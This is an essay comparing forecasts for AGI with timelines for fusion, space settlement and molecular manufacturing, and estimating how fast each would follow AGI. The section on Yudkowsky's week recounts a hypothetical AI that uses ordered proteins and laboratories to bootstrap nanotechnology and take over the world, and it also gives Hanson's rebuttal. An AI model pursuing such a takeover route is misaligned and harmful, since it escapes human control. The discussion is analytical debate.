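An outpost can import whatever it can't make. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, but they depend on regular cargo flights. A self-sufficient settlement would have to do without them for good. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, expresses the requirement as a balance for each essential material:

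dS/dt = P + I − L − C

A settlement's usable stock of each item grows through local production and imports, and shrinks through losses and whatever growth ties up. The settlement is self-sufficient if it can keep every stock above its minimum without imports. A reserve only delays a shortage. With 100 tonnes to spare and a net loss of 10 tonnes a year, the settlement lasts ten years. Each item has to balance separately, because a surplus of steel can't replace a missing sensor or catalyst.

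Equipment also wears out. In Turyshev's example, 1,000 residents need about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per person each year, including enough for 1 percent growth. If the settlement were on the Moon, supplying this from Earth would require launching roughly 7,200 tonnes to low Earth orbit every year, about three times what the world now launches. Making the equipment locally raises the settlement's average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. The higher figure is about 45 times as much per person as people use on Earth.

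Wear also limits how large a settlement can get. If a fraction δ of the equipment wears out and P tonnes of new equipment arrive each year, the total can never exceed P/δ. Turyshev calculates that a build-up that would take 9 years at 3,000 tonnes a year takes about 13 with wear included, which implies that about 6 percent of the equipment wears out each year. At 1,000 tonnes a year, the total levels off near 17,000 tonnes, below his target of 27,000.

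A thousand people could not run the factories that make all this equipment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people and buys its machines from other companies. A settlement would also need medicines, pumps, solar cells and the machines that make them. Musk has suggested a million people for Mars, but no city of a million on Earth makes everything it uses. Until a settlement of that size could make its own equipment, replacing it at Turyshev's rate would take about 200 Starship flights a day, even using the Moon's more favourable ratio.

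A space settlement can become self-sufficient with either a very large population or machines that do most of the skilled work. The second route looks much easier, but machines able to design, run and repair a whole industrial economy would be close to AGI. Molecular manufacturing could reduce the number of factories needed by making chips and medicines with the same equipment. Metzger and colleagues left nanotechnology out of their analysis because it did not yet exist, but compared it to the single-celled life that first colonised bare ground on Earth.

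Turyshev thinks pilot plants and habitats that can recover from breakdowns are realistic within 10 to 20 years, given steady investment, and that broader industry would take decades more. He gives no date for a population that could continue without Earth, partly because nobody knows whether people can bear and raise healthy children in low gravity. In one set of mouse experiments, the lowest gravity that preserved certain muscle functions was 0.67 of Earth's, while Mars has 0.38 and the Moon 0.17. AGI might design better experiments, but it would still take about twenty years to see whether a child conceived on Mars grows into a healthy adult.

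## Which would come before AGI: comparing the dates

Of the physical technologies, a fully reusable heavy rocket is expected first, perhaps next year, and molecular manufacturing last, perhaps next century. Current AGI forecasts run from 2027 to 2050, so AGI could come before almost all of these technologies or only before the slowest, depending on which forecast is right. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of AI and partly because they use different thresholds for AGI.

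### What the forecasters mean by AGI

The latest date for AGI, 2050, is based on one of the hardest tests. It is the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026, in Korean) gives the panel's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10 percent at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what the person costs. The 2050 date applies only if AGI comes before 2100, and the institute's June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, puts the median chance of this at 80 percent.

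Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, has carried the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* since Anthony (2020) posted it. A prediction market of the same name on Manifold repeats the criteria. These include that a single software system must reliably pass a two-hour conversation, using text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it. The system must also direct a robot that assembles a model car, so this definition demands some physical skill. The pooled date has barely moved. In October 2025 it was June 2033, in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 it was September 2032, and on Metaculus's own list in July it was October 2032.

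The AI Futures Project, a small research group, mostly avoids the word AGI and instead forecasts when AI will reach particular abilities. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) predicted when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that point moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group had moved its dates slightly earlier again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). In November it moved them much earlier, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave dates for two higher thresholds, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down.

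Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across the full range of human abilities, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). As a test, he suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

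| Forecast | What the AI must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Research AI so well that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Probably 2027 |
| The same | Outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, and so automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Show the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
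| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass the two-hour test and the rest of the list | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | Outperform top-tenth professionals at 90 percent of non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050 |

The AI in the first row need not be an AGI, since a system could be excellent at AI research and still be a poor lawyer. Some forecasts of AGI don't define it. For example, the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in October, and Lee asks how anyone will be able to score that prediction. By the report's own count, two of its ten predictions for the previous year came true, five partly came true and three failed.

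### Whether AGI has already arrived

On a loose enough definition, AGI came first, in September 2026. That month OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, which allows a fair comparison between models, and 99.9 percent on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported these scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. In an article headed "AGI has arrived" in the news outlet Expansión, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it had.

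If AGI means a machine that can solve most new puzzles a person can solve, Astra has a good claim to being AGI, which would then have come before commercial fusion, useful power from orbit and molecular factories. If it means a system that can do roughly all the intellectual work of skilled people, Astra falls well short. In November, Naam analysed data from inside the AI companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and found that AI succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. A company could hardly replace its researchers with a system that needed checking that often. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the commentator Zvi found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways in *AI #197*.

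These systems are very uneven. In November a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof, written with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that independent technical checks had succeeded by the 27th, though the institute that offers a prize for the proof has not yet accepted it. Yet Hassabis said in April that AI models still did not learn continuously from experience, lost track of information during long tasks and made basic mistakes in logic.

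### How far to trust the forecasts

Predictions of when AI will arrive have a poor record. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh found that predicted dates varied widely, with no sign of convergence and no visible difference between experts and non-experts. They thought models were generally more reliable than expert judgement, but recent models of AI progress have not been very stable either.

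In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be making AI progress 1.7 times as fast in November. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Eli Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had already produced the 1.7-fold speed-up. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027. The forecast could easily move back, since it shifted by three years in only three months.

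METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up from 1.3 to 3. Naam adds that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending explains much of the acceleration. Zvi agrees that dates should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent.

Forecasters who expected slower progress have also done badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. In late 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving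 a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, but Todd found them closer than most.

This record suggests that 2050 is too late, and the panel answered before anyone had seen Astra or METR's findings. It is less clear how much too late, because most of Todd's examples are tests and revenue, whereas AGI requires dependable work on messy problems. Naam finds that estimates from AI test scores overstate the length of the tasks AI can reliably do at OpenAI by a factor of 33. If the real figure doubled every four months, it would reach today's estimates in about 20 months, but it grew much more slowly than that between June and October. A central date near Metaculus's 2032, with a substantial chance of a much later one, seems more defensible than 2027 or 2050.

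### The chance that molecular manufacturing comes first

A simple formula turns two uncertain dates into a chance for each order. Suppose molecular manufacturing has the same small chance x of arriving in every year, AGI has a chance a, and neither affects the other. The probability that molecular manufacturing comes first is then:

x / (x + a)

In any year that begins with neither, the odds on which arrives next are x to a, and the empty years before it make no difference. A technology with a median date m years away has a yearly chance of about 0.69/m, so the formula also works directly with medians:

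P = m_AGI / (m_AGI + m_MM)

Ben Snodin's *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* gives a median of 2110 for advanced nanotechnology, if it is possible, which is 84 years away. If AGI's median is six years away, P is 6/90, or 6.7 percent. Assuming a 50 percent chance that the technology is possible at all, which is near the middle of Snodin's range, halves this to about 3 percent. If AGI's median is 24 years away, as the panel thinks, P is 24/108, or 22 percent, which halves to 11 percent. Allowing for the panel's 20 percent chance of no AGI before 2100 raises that to roughly 14 percent.

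The assumption of a constant yearly chance fits AGI forecasts fairly well. In October 2025, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045. A constant chance with the same median would give a range from about the end of 2028 to early 2041, so the assumption only somewhat underweights late arrivals. It fits molecular manufacturing much worse, because it gives next year the same chance of arrival as any later year. Ruling out arrival in the next ten years while keeping the 2110 median lowers the 3 percent figure to about 1 percent and the 11 percent figure to about 9 percent.

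A more serious problem with using 2110 is that Snodin's guess took AI's help into account, whereas molecular manufacturing would have to arrive without AGI's help to come first. A better starting point is Snodin's 1 to 2 percent chance that it arrives by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. If the technology is possible, that is about 0.17 percent a year from 2022, compared with 0.8 percent from the 2110 median. The probability that molecular manufacturing comes before AGI is then about 0.7 percent if the median date for AGI is six years away, and 3 percent if it is 24 years away. The 3 percent figure is probably too low, since the yearly chance should rise over the decades as researchers make progress.

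The two arrival dates are also not independent. Better AI would bring both closer, which makes molecular manufacturing less likely to come first. A world war or a long depression would probably delay both and have little effect on their order. A pause in AI development alone would make molecular manufacturing more likely to come first. Adding 20 years to a six-year median for AGI raises the simple formula's answer from 3 percent to 12 percent.

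Allowing for all this, I put the chance that molecular manufacturing comes before AGI at 1 or 2 percent if Metaculus's date for AGI is right, and at 5 to 10 percent if the panel's is.

### Fusion and space against the same dates

For fusion, the order depends mostly on the milestone. Suppose the first plant to sell net electricity is at least five years away, with a median date of 2033, in line with Commonwealth Fusion Systems' plan for the early 2030s. If AGI's median date is 2032, fusion has about a 42 percent chance of coming first. The chance falls to about 31 percent if the plant's median date slips to 2036, as fusion's history of delays suggests it might. It is about 5 percent if AGI's median date is two years away, and 72 percent if it is 24 years away.

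If the first fusion plant opened in 2033, fusion would supply a tenth of the world's electricity in 2053 or 2063, later than even the panel's date for AGI. AGI would also need time to spread, and Todd points out that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. But an AGI built in 2032 would have to take more than 20 years to spread for fusion to reach that share first.

The table compares each milestone with three dates for AGI. "Before" means that the physical technology probably comes first.

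| Milestone | Rough date | AGI in 2027–2029 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that positions single atoms | 1989 | Before | Before | Before |
| Cheap, fast molecular manufacturing | 2110, if possible | After | After | After |
| First fusion plant selling net electricity | 2033–2036 | After | Close | Before |
| Fusion at a tenth of world electricity | 2053–2063 or later | After | After | Probably after |
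| Fully reusable heavy rocket in regular service | Late 2020s | Close | Before | Before |
| Affordable power from orbit | 2050s at the earliest | After | After | Probably after |
| Lunar industry that makes most of its own equipment | Several decades away | After | After | Probably after |
| Settlement that can survive without Earth | No credible date | After | After | After |

The last row would stay the same under almost any AGI forecast, because a settlement small enough to build soon would need machines close to AGI.

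### Why AI has the advantage

These dates are uncertain, so the reasons behind them matter too. One reason to expect AI first is that programmers can change software and test it within hours, on many computers at once. Computers can also check some of the results. The Riemann proof originally ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and the independent checks took about a week. By contrast, the Ottawa researchers who build with single atoms take a new image after each small step. Inc. Russia's claim that AI cannot shorten real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology is a little too strong, because better predictions can reduce the number of experiments, though someone still has to run the rest.

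Sales of AI products also fund further AI development. Snodin expects the first steps towards molecular manufacturing to have few commercial uses, so companies have little reason to take them, whereas an AI company can sell each improvement within weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is at least a thousand times Snodin's estimate of the money going into advanced nanotechnology. Money lets AI companies try many approaches at once, though fusion shows that it doesn't guarantee success.

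AGI may not need new kinds of hardware, while each of the other technologies needs machines that nobody has yet built or run at scale. AGI has this advantage only if present methods are nearly enough. If it needed a hundred times more computing power than companies now have, it too would be delayed while they built more chip factories and power stations.

AI's lead looks even larger if we compare how close each technology is to driving its own growth. Molecular manufacturing reaches that point when a factory can make all the parts for another factory, and no existing device makes any part of its successor. AI reaches it when a system can take over AI research. AI already does some of the work of building better AI, even if METR has overestimated the present speed-up.

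### Whether AGI needs an idea nobody has had

The main argument against AI coming first is that AGI might require discoveries that more money can't guarantee by any particular date. In 2022, Snodin wrote that the plans for atomically precise manufacturing were arguably a more plausible blueprint for advanced nanotechnology than existing machine learning was for AGI. Engineers know roughly what a molecular factory would have to contain, but nobody then had a comparable list for general intelligence, and Hassabis's list of abilities that AI lacks suggests that some components are still missing.

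The comparison is out of date, because machine learning has since gained abilities that most forecasters expected decades later. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, now says that intelligence no longer limits the models. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), he thinks the remaining gaps are specialist knowledge, "plumbing" and experimentation. Wang may be biased, since his company sells AI, and continual learning may prove harder than plumbing. But even if a missing idea delayed the median date for AGI by decades, to 2076, the simple formula would still give molecular manufacturing only a 19 percent chance of coming first. Having a design for the machine is of limited use, because much of the uncertainty is about whether anyone can build it at all.

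### Whether specialised AI could bring nanotechnology first

Another argument is that AI will advance quickly, but that nanotechnology will benefit before AGI exists. Molecular machines are small and obey well-understood physics, and researchers can test them far faster than they can test a theory about a society. An AI designing them would not need to understand people, politics or language. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and can do almost nothing else. On this view, a few more such specialized programs could produce advanced nanotechnology years before anyone builds a general intelligence. Snodin also finds it plausible that AI could lead to surprisingly fast progress before it becomes transformative.

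AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and molecular manufacturing has no comparable data. The Ottawa papers report fewer than a thousand attempts at their main operations, all on one material. Simulations could supply more data, but simulations of diamond-building tools have been unreliable. Somebody would also have to design the whole factory, find out why it failed and repair it. An AI system that could do all that would have many of the abilities of an AGI.

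Recent scientific work has also weakened the case that specialised programs will lead. The physicists Venkatesa Chandrasekaran and Nathaniel Craig both used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, for their work on quantum gravity and particle physics. If the best AI for molecular engineering is also a general model, nanotechnology has less time to arrive before AGI.

Suppose that specialised AI nevertheless made progress towards molecular manufacturing ten times faster, raising the yearly chance of achieving it from 0.17 to 1.7 percent if the technology is possible. Molecular manufacturing would then have about a 6 percent chance of coming first if AGI's median is six years away, and about 18 percent if it is 24 years away. So the argument matters most if general AI stalls for decades while specialised AI keeps improving. That could happen, for example, if governments restricted general models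 but allowed scientific ones.

The argument is stronger for biotechnology. Living cells store information densely and use energy very efficiently, and some sceptics doubt that any artificial nanomachine could do much better. AI tools may therefore produce new proteins, viruses and microbes long before they produce a diamond factory. These would not count as molecular manufacturing, because they would not make cheap computers or rockets. But an engineered microbe can copy itself and could be very dangerous without AGI.

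## If AGI comes first: how soon the others would follow

AGI would make skilled thought abundant, but developing a new technology also requires testing designs, building factories for the ones that work and finding the energy to run them. AGI could shorten the design work almost at once. Tests and construction would speed up less, because concrete takes time to set, and testing how long a reactor wall lasts means waiting for it to wear out. The delay between AGI and the other technologies therefore depends mainly on how much of the remaining work is physical and how far AI can speed that part up.

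### A simple speed limit

Suppose a programme would take people 30 years, and experiments and construction make up a fraction f of that time. If AGI gets through the physical part k times as fast and does everything else almost instantly, the programme takes about:

t = 30f / k years

Here k refers to elapsed time. If an AI runs ten experiments side by side instead of one after another, k is ten, even though each experiment takes as long as before. The values below are illustrations, since nobody has measured f or k for either technology:

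| Case | f | k | Years after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion, slow | 0.9 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Fusion, middle | 0.8 | 4 | 6 |
| Fusion, fast | 0.6 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Molecular manufacturing, slow | 0.7 | 3 | 7 |
| Molecular manufacturing, middle | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Molecular manufacturing, fast | 0.3 | 30 | 0.3 |

Fusion has the higher f and the lower k because its test machines are huge and take years to build. Molecular experiments use tiny samples, and a laboratory can repeat them many times a day.

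But thirty years is probably too short for molecular manufacturing. Ben Snodin's guess about past progress implies another 315 years of work at the old pace, or about 16 years with the middle values of f and k. The formula also assumes that thinking takes no time. If AGI made thinking only ten times faster, a 30-year programme would take three years in the middle case instead of 1.5.

### Yudkowsky's week

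In 2006 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that reaches molecular nanotechnology about a week after it becomes able to work out how proteins fold. It gets existing laboratories to make a first set of simple molecular machines, then uses those to build better ones. He assumed the AI thinks a million times faster than a person, so a week gives it about 19,000 years of thinking time. It spends most of the week waiting for people to make and deliver things.

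Yudkowsky expected the AI to choose molecular machinery because very small parts can move very quickly, and atoms are a ready supply of identical, precise components from which the machines could copy themselves. The AI would also need only one route to work, so it could try another if the first was blocked. He said he had made the scenario up, and he thought a smarter mind might find a better one.

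To finish a 30-year programme in a week when half the work is physical, the AI would have to do the physical part almost 800 times faster than people. The scenario is easier to believe if the physical share, f, is tiny because the AI understands the physics so well that its designs work with hardly any testing. Whether f could be that small is the main point in dispute between the fast view and the slow one.

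AI has since become good at predicting how proteins fold, the problem Yudkowsky used as his starting point. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, but nobody has gone on to build a molecular factory. This suggests that protein folding was a smaller part of building one than it looked in 2006. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is too narrow a program to show what an AGI would do.

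Yudkowsky was more cautious about human engineers. In *Total Nano Domination* (2008), he was willing to believe that many countries might approach nanotechnology gradually, with none getting a sudden lead. A factory might make 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need an expensive chip from outside. Debugging would also be slow. He thought Drexler's *Nanosystems* was properly conservative except in assuming that a failed part fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. His timeline of a week therefore requires an AI far better than people at both finding faults and inventing machines.

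### Why Hanson and the chemists expect delays

In the same 2008 debate, Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky. In *Whither Manufacturing?*, he disputed the idea that a fridge-sized home appliance could make almost anything from a few cartridges of material, quickly and cheaply enough to replace most other manufacturing. In bulk processing, output grows with a plant's volume, while the cost of the machinery grows roughly with its surface area. A plant with eight times the output therefore costs only about four times as much, which favours big central factories. Manufacturers also rely on skilled workers and often don't know exactly how they achieve their quality, so an AI could not simply learn the method from a manual.

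Hanson doubted that anyone could fully automate manufacturing without full AI, but that doubt doesn't apply once AGI exists. His point about undocumented skill still applies, because AGI would have to learn that skill in real factories. He also doubted that an AI could take over the world with a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky answered that ribosomes are already fairly general molecular factories and can copy themselves. Hanson replied that the takeover scenario assumed an extreme degree of intelligence, since a week-old machine would have to turn those proteins into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's. Hanson's point seems stronger, because most of the work lies in getting from machines that make proteins to machines that make everything else.

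Hanson had made a broader version of the argument in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999). He wrote that most wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour, so future factories and colonies are unlikely to be as self-sufficient as futurists expect. He thought manufacturing might improve slowly, with no nanotechnology revolution, and that nearby space might stay empty until people could launch a lot of mass cheaply. Launch is now getting cheaper without AGI, so its cost may no longer be an obstacle by the time AGI arrives.

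Chemists and physicists who work with single atoms raise the more specific objection that simulation can't replace experiment. Solving the quantum equations exactly takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so even a superintelligence would have to use approximations for a large machine. It would need measurements to find out where those approximations fail, as they did when the Ottawa researchers calculated bond strengths.

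Laboratory work also runs into problems that simulations don't include. When Philip Moriarty's group tried to work on diamond, each time the atoms at the end of the microscope's tip were damaged, they had to move the tip to a metal surface, repair it there and bring it back. On silicon, a voltage pulse or a gentle push was usually enough to repair it.

An AGI could learn such things much faster than one university group by running a thousand microscopes day and night, but somebody would first have to build them. The chemists' objection makes a wait of only a week very unlikely, but it gives little reason to expect a wait of fifty years.

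### A century of research in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, takes a position between these two. It argues that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. That period begins when AI systems can together do almost as much research thinking as all human researchers, which Forethought expected within two decades and perhaps much sooner.

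Their forecast uses a standard kind of economic model, in which new technology depends on research effort L and on the technology A that already exists:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^φ

The constant c sets the scale. If λ is less than 1, doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice the output, because some duplicate each other's work. If φ is less than 1, each further percentage gain in technology takes more effort, because people find the easy ideas first. So tenfold faster progress needs far more than ten times the effort. Forethought calculates that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year.

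Human research effort grows about 4 percent a year. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, as companies ran more efficient models on more chips. In its conservative case, that effort grows fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers. Over ten years that is a ten-million-fold increase, enough for more than 300 years of progress at today's pace if experiments and equipment don't limit it. To allow for these limits, Forethought raises its estimate of the increase needed for a century's progress to 10,000-fold, which is still far below the increase in the conservative case.

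AGI's help would not be instantly available in either case. Forethought gives the example of an initial AI workforce equal to 100,000 expert researchers, compared with about ten million human researchers. The AI workforce would match the human one in about 17 months if it grew 25-fold a year, or in almost three years if it grew fivefold a year.

The argument is weaker in how it allows for experiments. Forethought points out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computing could advance quickly while medicine and particle physics made no progress. That may be enough to support the forecast of a century's progress in a decade, but it doesn't show how soon fusion or molecular manufacturing would follow, because those two might be among the fields that lag.

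Forethought's other replies are more relevant to these technologies. It argues that if experiments are scarce, AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing and analysing them. AI could also reuse old data, and high profits would attract money for more laboratories. In the formula, better choices lower f and more equipment raises k. Neither could shorten an experiment meant to show what happens after ten years.

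### What AI has contributed so far

The largest gains measured so far are in calculation. In 2025, researchers including a team at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory used AI to work out which parts of the SPARC tokamak's wall would be shaded from the plasma's heat. One such calculation had taken about 30 minutes, and the AI did it in a few milliseconds. It covered only 15 tiles of the wall, and it does not speed up SPARC's assembly.

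AI has helped to control real plasmas too. In 2024, a program at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego predicted a damaging instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjusted the plasma to avoid it. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that it would work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on controlling SPARC. They can't measure any improvement on SPARC until it starts running.

In materials science, Microsoft's MatterGen proposes new crystals with properties that the user requests. In one test, researchers asked for a material with a bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals, and the sample they made measured 169. That is impressive for a compound proposed by a computer, but it was only one material, and researchers still had to make it. A fusion plant needs a wall that survives years of neutron bombardment, which is much harder to check.

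Protein design is the clearest case of AI reducing laboratory work. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that 16 percent of the antibodies its AI designed from scratch bound to their targets, compared with less than 0.1 percent for earlier computer methods. Chemists therefore need to test perhaps 160 times fewer designs to find one that works. The time needed falls by much less, because a laboratory can test thousands of proteins at once, so producing and measuring 20 may take nearly as long as thousands.

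AI can also plan the experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and reported in early 2026 that the system had cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40 percent. It tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. These are the companies' own figures, but the project shows roughly how research after AGI might work, with machines running many cheap tests while the AI waits for each round's results.

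None of these gains involves building with single atoms, where experiments are slower and data much scarcer. They support a large speed-up in design and a modest one in laboratory work, but at present they don't support a value of k anywhere near 800.

### From designs to an industrial explosion

Once a design works, its effect on the world depends on how fast factories can multiply. Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, both at Forethought, call very fast growth of this kind an industrial explosion. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide it into three phases:

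1. AI directs human workers, who do the physical labour.
2. Robots and other machines build more machines without human labour.
3. Atomically precise manufacturing takes over.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, output could double every few years or even every few months at current rates of building factories and robots. The growth rates of living things suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days. Both estimates assume that AI and dexterous robots can replace almost all skilled human labour. Forethought admits that today's general-purpose robots are about as dexterous as a very drunk person.

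The most detailed estimate for the second phase is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the equipment each one held. He treated robots and chips as two more products, then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. He assumed no new technology and no superintelligence.

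| Quantity | Binder's estimate |
|---|---|
| Doubling time once production is fully automated | About 1 year |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Doubling time if half of output is reinvested | 20 months |
| Doubling time without fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years |
| First doubling of electricity supply after AGI | About 4 years |
| Second doubling of electricity supply | 2 more years |

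The last two rows matter most for the years just after AGI. The world would start with very few capable robots and too few machine tools to make more, so total production would take several years to double for the first time. Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first because investors would outbid each other for machinery and construction workers.

Growth could then be very fast even if some jobs still needed people. If people had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, since everyone from the other nineteen tasks could move to that one. Regulation could slow this growth, but Binder thinks it could not stop it everywhere, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that refused.

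His calculation is good evidence that labour is the main thing preventing fast industrial growth today, but it is weaker evidence about timing, because the tables describe factories that already work. They don't include data on how long an AI would take to learn to run a chip factory, or how many robots would break down while it learned.

His figures could also be too slow, because they assume production methods designed for people. *Toward deep automation*, an essay in Drexler's newsletter, describes a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A chain of 1,000 simple machines, each making one motion, can do the work of 1,000 general-purpose robots or more. Critics of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also thought its estimates too low. David Manheim argued that the best workers may be many times better than average, so AI could gain more than Forethought assumed by directing human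 labour well. Another reader saw no reason to think evolution had found the fastest possible doubling time. That is fair, but a factory that makes many other things has more to copy than bacteria that double in ten minutes and make only more bacteria.

### How close together they would come

An industrial explosion requires neither molecular manufacturing nor fusion, so AGI could transform industry even if Drexler's factory turns out to be impossible. In Binder's scenario, the growing economy runs on solar panels, batteries and present-day nuclear plants. Fusion might never catch up with these sources. If the world's electricity supply quadrupled in six years, as he estimates, a tenth of it would be about 1,400 gigawatts. Starting from one 400-megawatt plant, fusion would need twelve doublings to supply that much, instead of the ten it would need to supply a tenth of today's electricity.

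If each new fusion plant needed 5 kilograms of tritium to start, the fleet could double only about once every two years, even with a 5 percent breeding surplus. AGI might loosen that limit by designing a plant that needed only 1 kilogram. The first such plant could breed enough to start a second in about four months, and construction would then probably take longer than breeding the tritium.

In space, AGI would supply robots that can repair unfamiliar machinery without help, the most obvious thing missing from Metzger and colleagues' plan for lunar industry. The plan allows two years for each generation of equipment. If each generation took only nine months, the time their figures imply for copying the first set, the sixth would be ready less than four years after the first began work. A self-sufficient settlement would take much longer, because AGI could not shorten the twenty-year wait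 to learn whether children grow up healthy in low gravity.

Snodin's guesses imply a longer wait for molecular manufacturing than Forethought's. He gave it a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2040 if it is possible and transformative AI comes before then. If that AI is about equally likely to come in any year up to 2040, this implies a typical gap of around a decade. His guess dates from 2022, before the evidence for fast AI progress and the Ottawa experiments, so a somewhat shorter gap now seems reasonable. If the technology is possible, two to fifteen years is a fair range. The low end requires AI that quickly goes well beyond human ability, and the high end allows for a long series of failed prototypes.

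Without AGI, the first commercial fusion plant and the first molecular factory might be 75 years apart. If AGI arrives in 2032, working versions of fusion power, molecular manufacturing and lunar industry could all follow by the late 2040s, perhaps within a few years of one another. Governments would then have much less time to learn from one technology before the next appeared. Whether that is more dangerous depends partly on how much AGI also helps with defence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the time pressure with the Cuban Missile Crisis, which took thirteen days and would have taken 31 hours at ten times the pace.

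## How an earlier build-out would change AI development

AI developers need computing hardware, electricity, and sites with enough power and room. One possible route to AI also requires detailed knowledge of the human brain. If molecular manufacturing came before AGI, it could make hardware so cheap that far more people could afford to build powerful AI. Fusion would matter much less because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing, although waiting for a power supply can delay a project for years. Orbit has plenty of sunlight and no nearby residents, but putting computers there is currently expensive.

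### Computers from a molecular factory

Drexler's best-known design for a molecular computer uses sliding rods about a nanometre wide instead of electronics. A knob on one rod either blocks another rod or lets it move, which is enough to build any logic circuit. According to Freitas, a processor of this kind with a million logic gates would be about 400 nanometres across, weigh 10^-16 kilograms, use 60 billionths of a watt and carry out a billion instructions a second.

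Drexler's design would execute more than 10^16 instructions per joule. An AI accelerator, the specialised chip that data centres use for AI, now performs roughly 10^12 arithmetic operations per joule. An instruction is not quite the same as an arithmetic operation, so the comparison is rough, but Drexler's design would be thousands of times more efficient.

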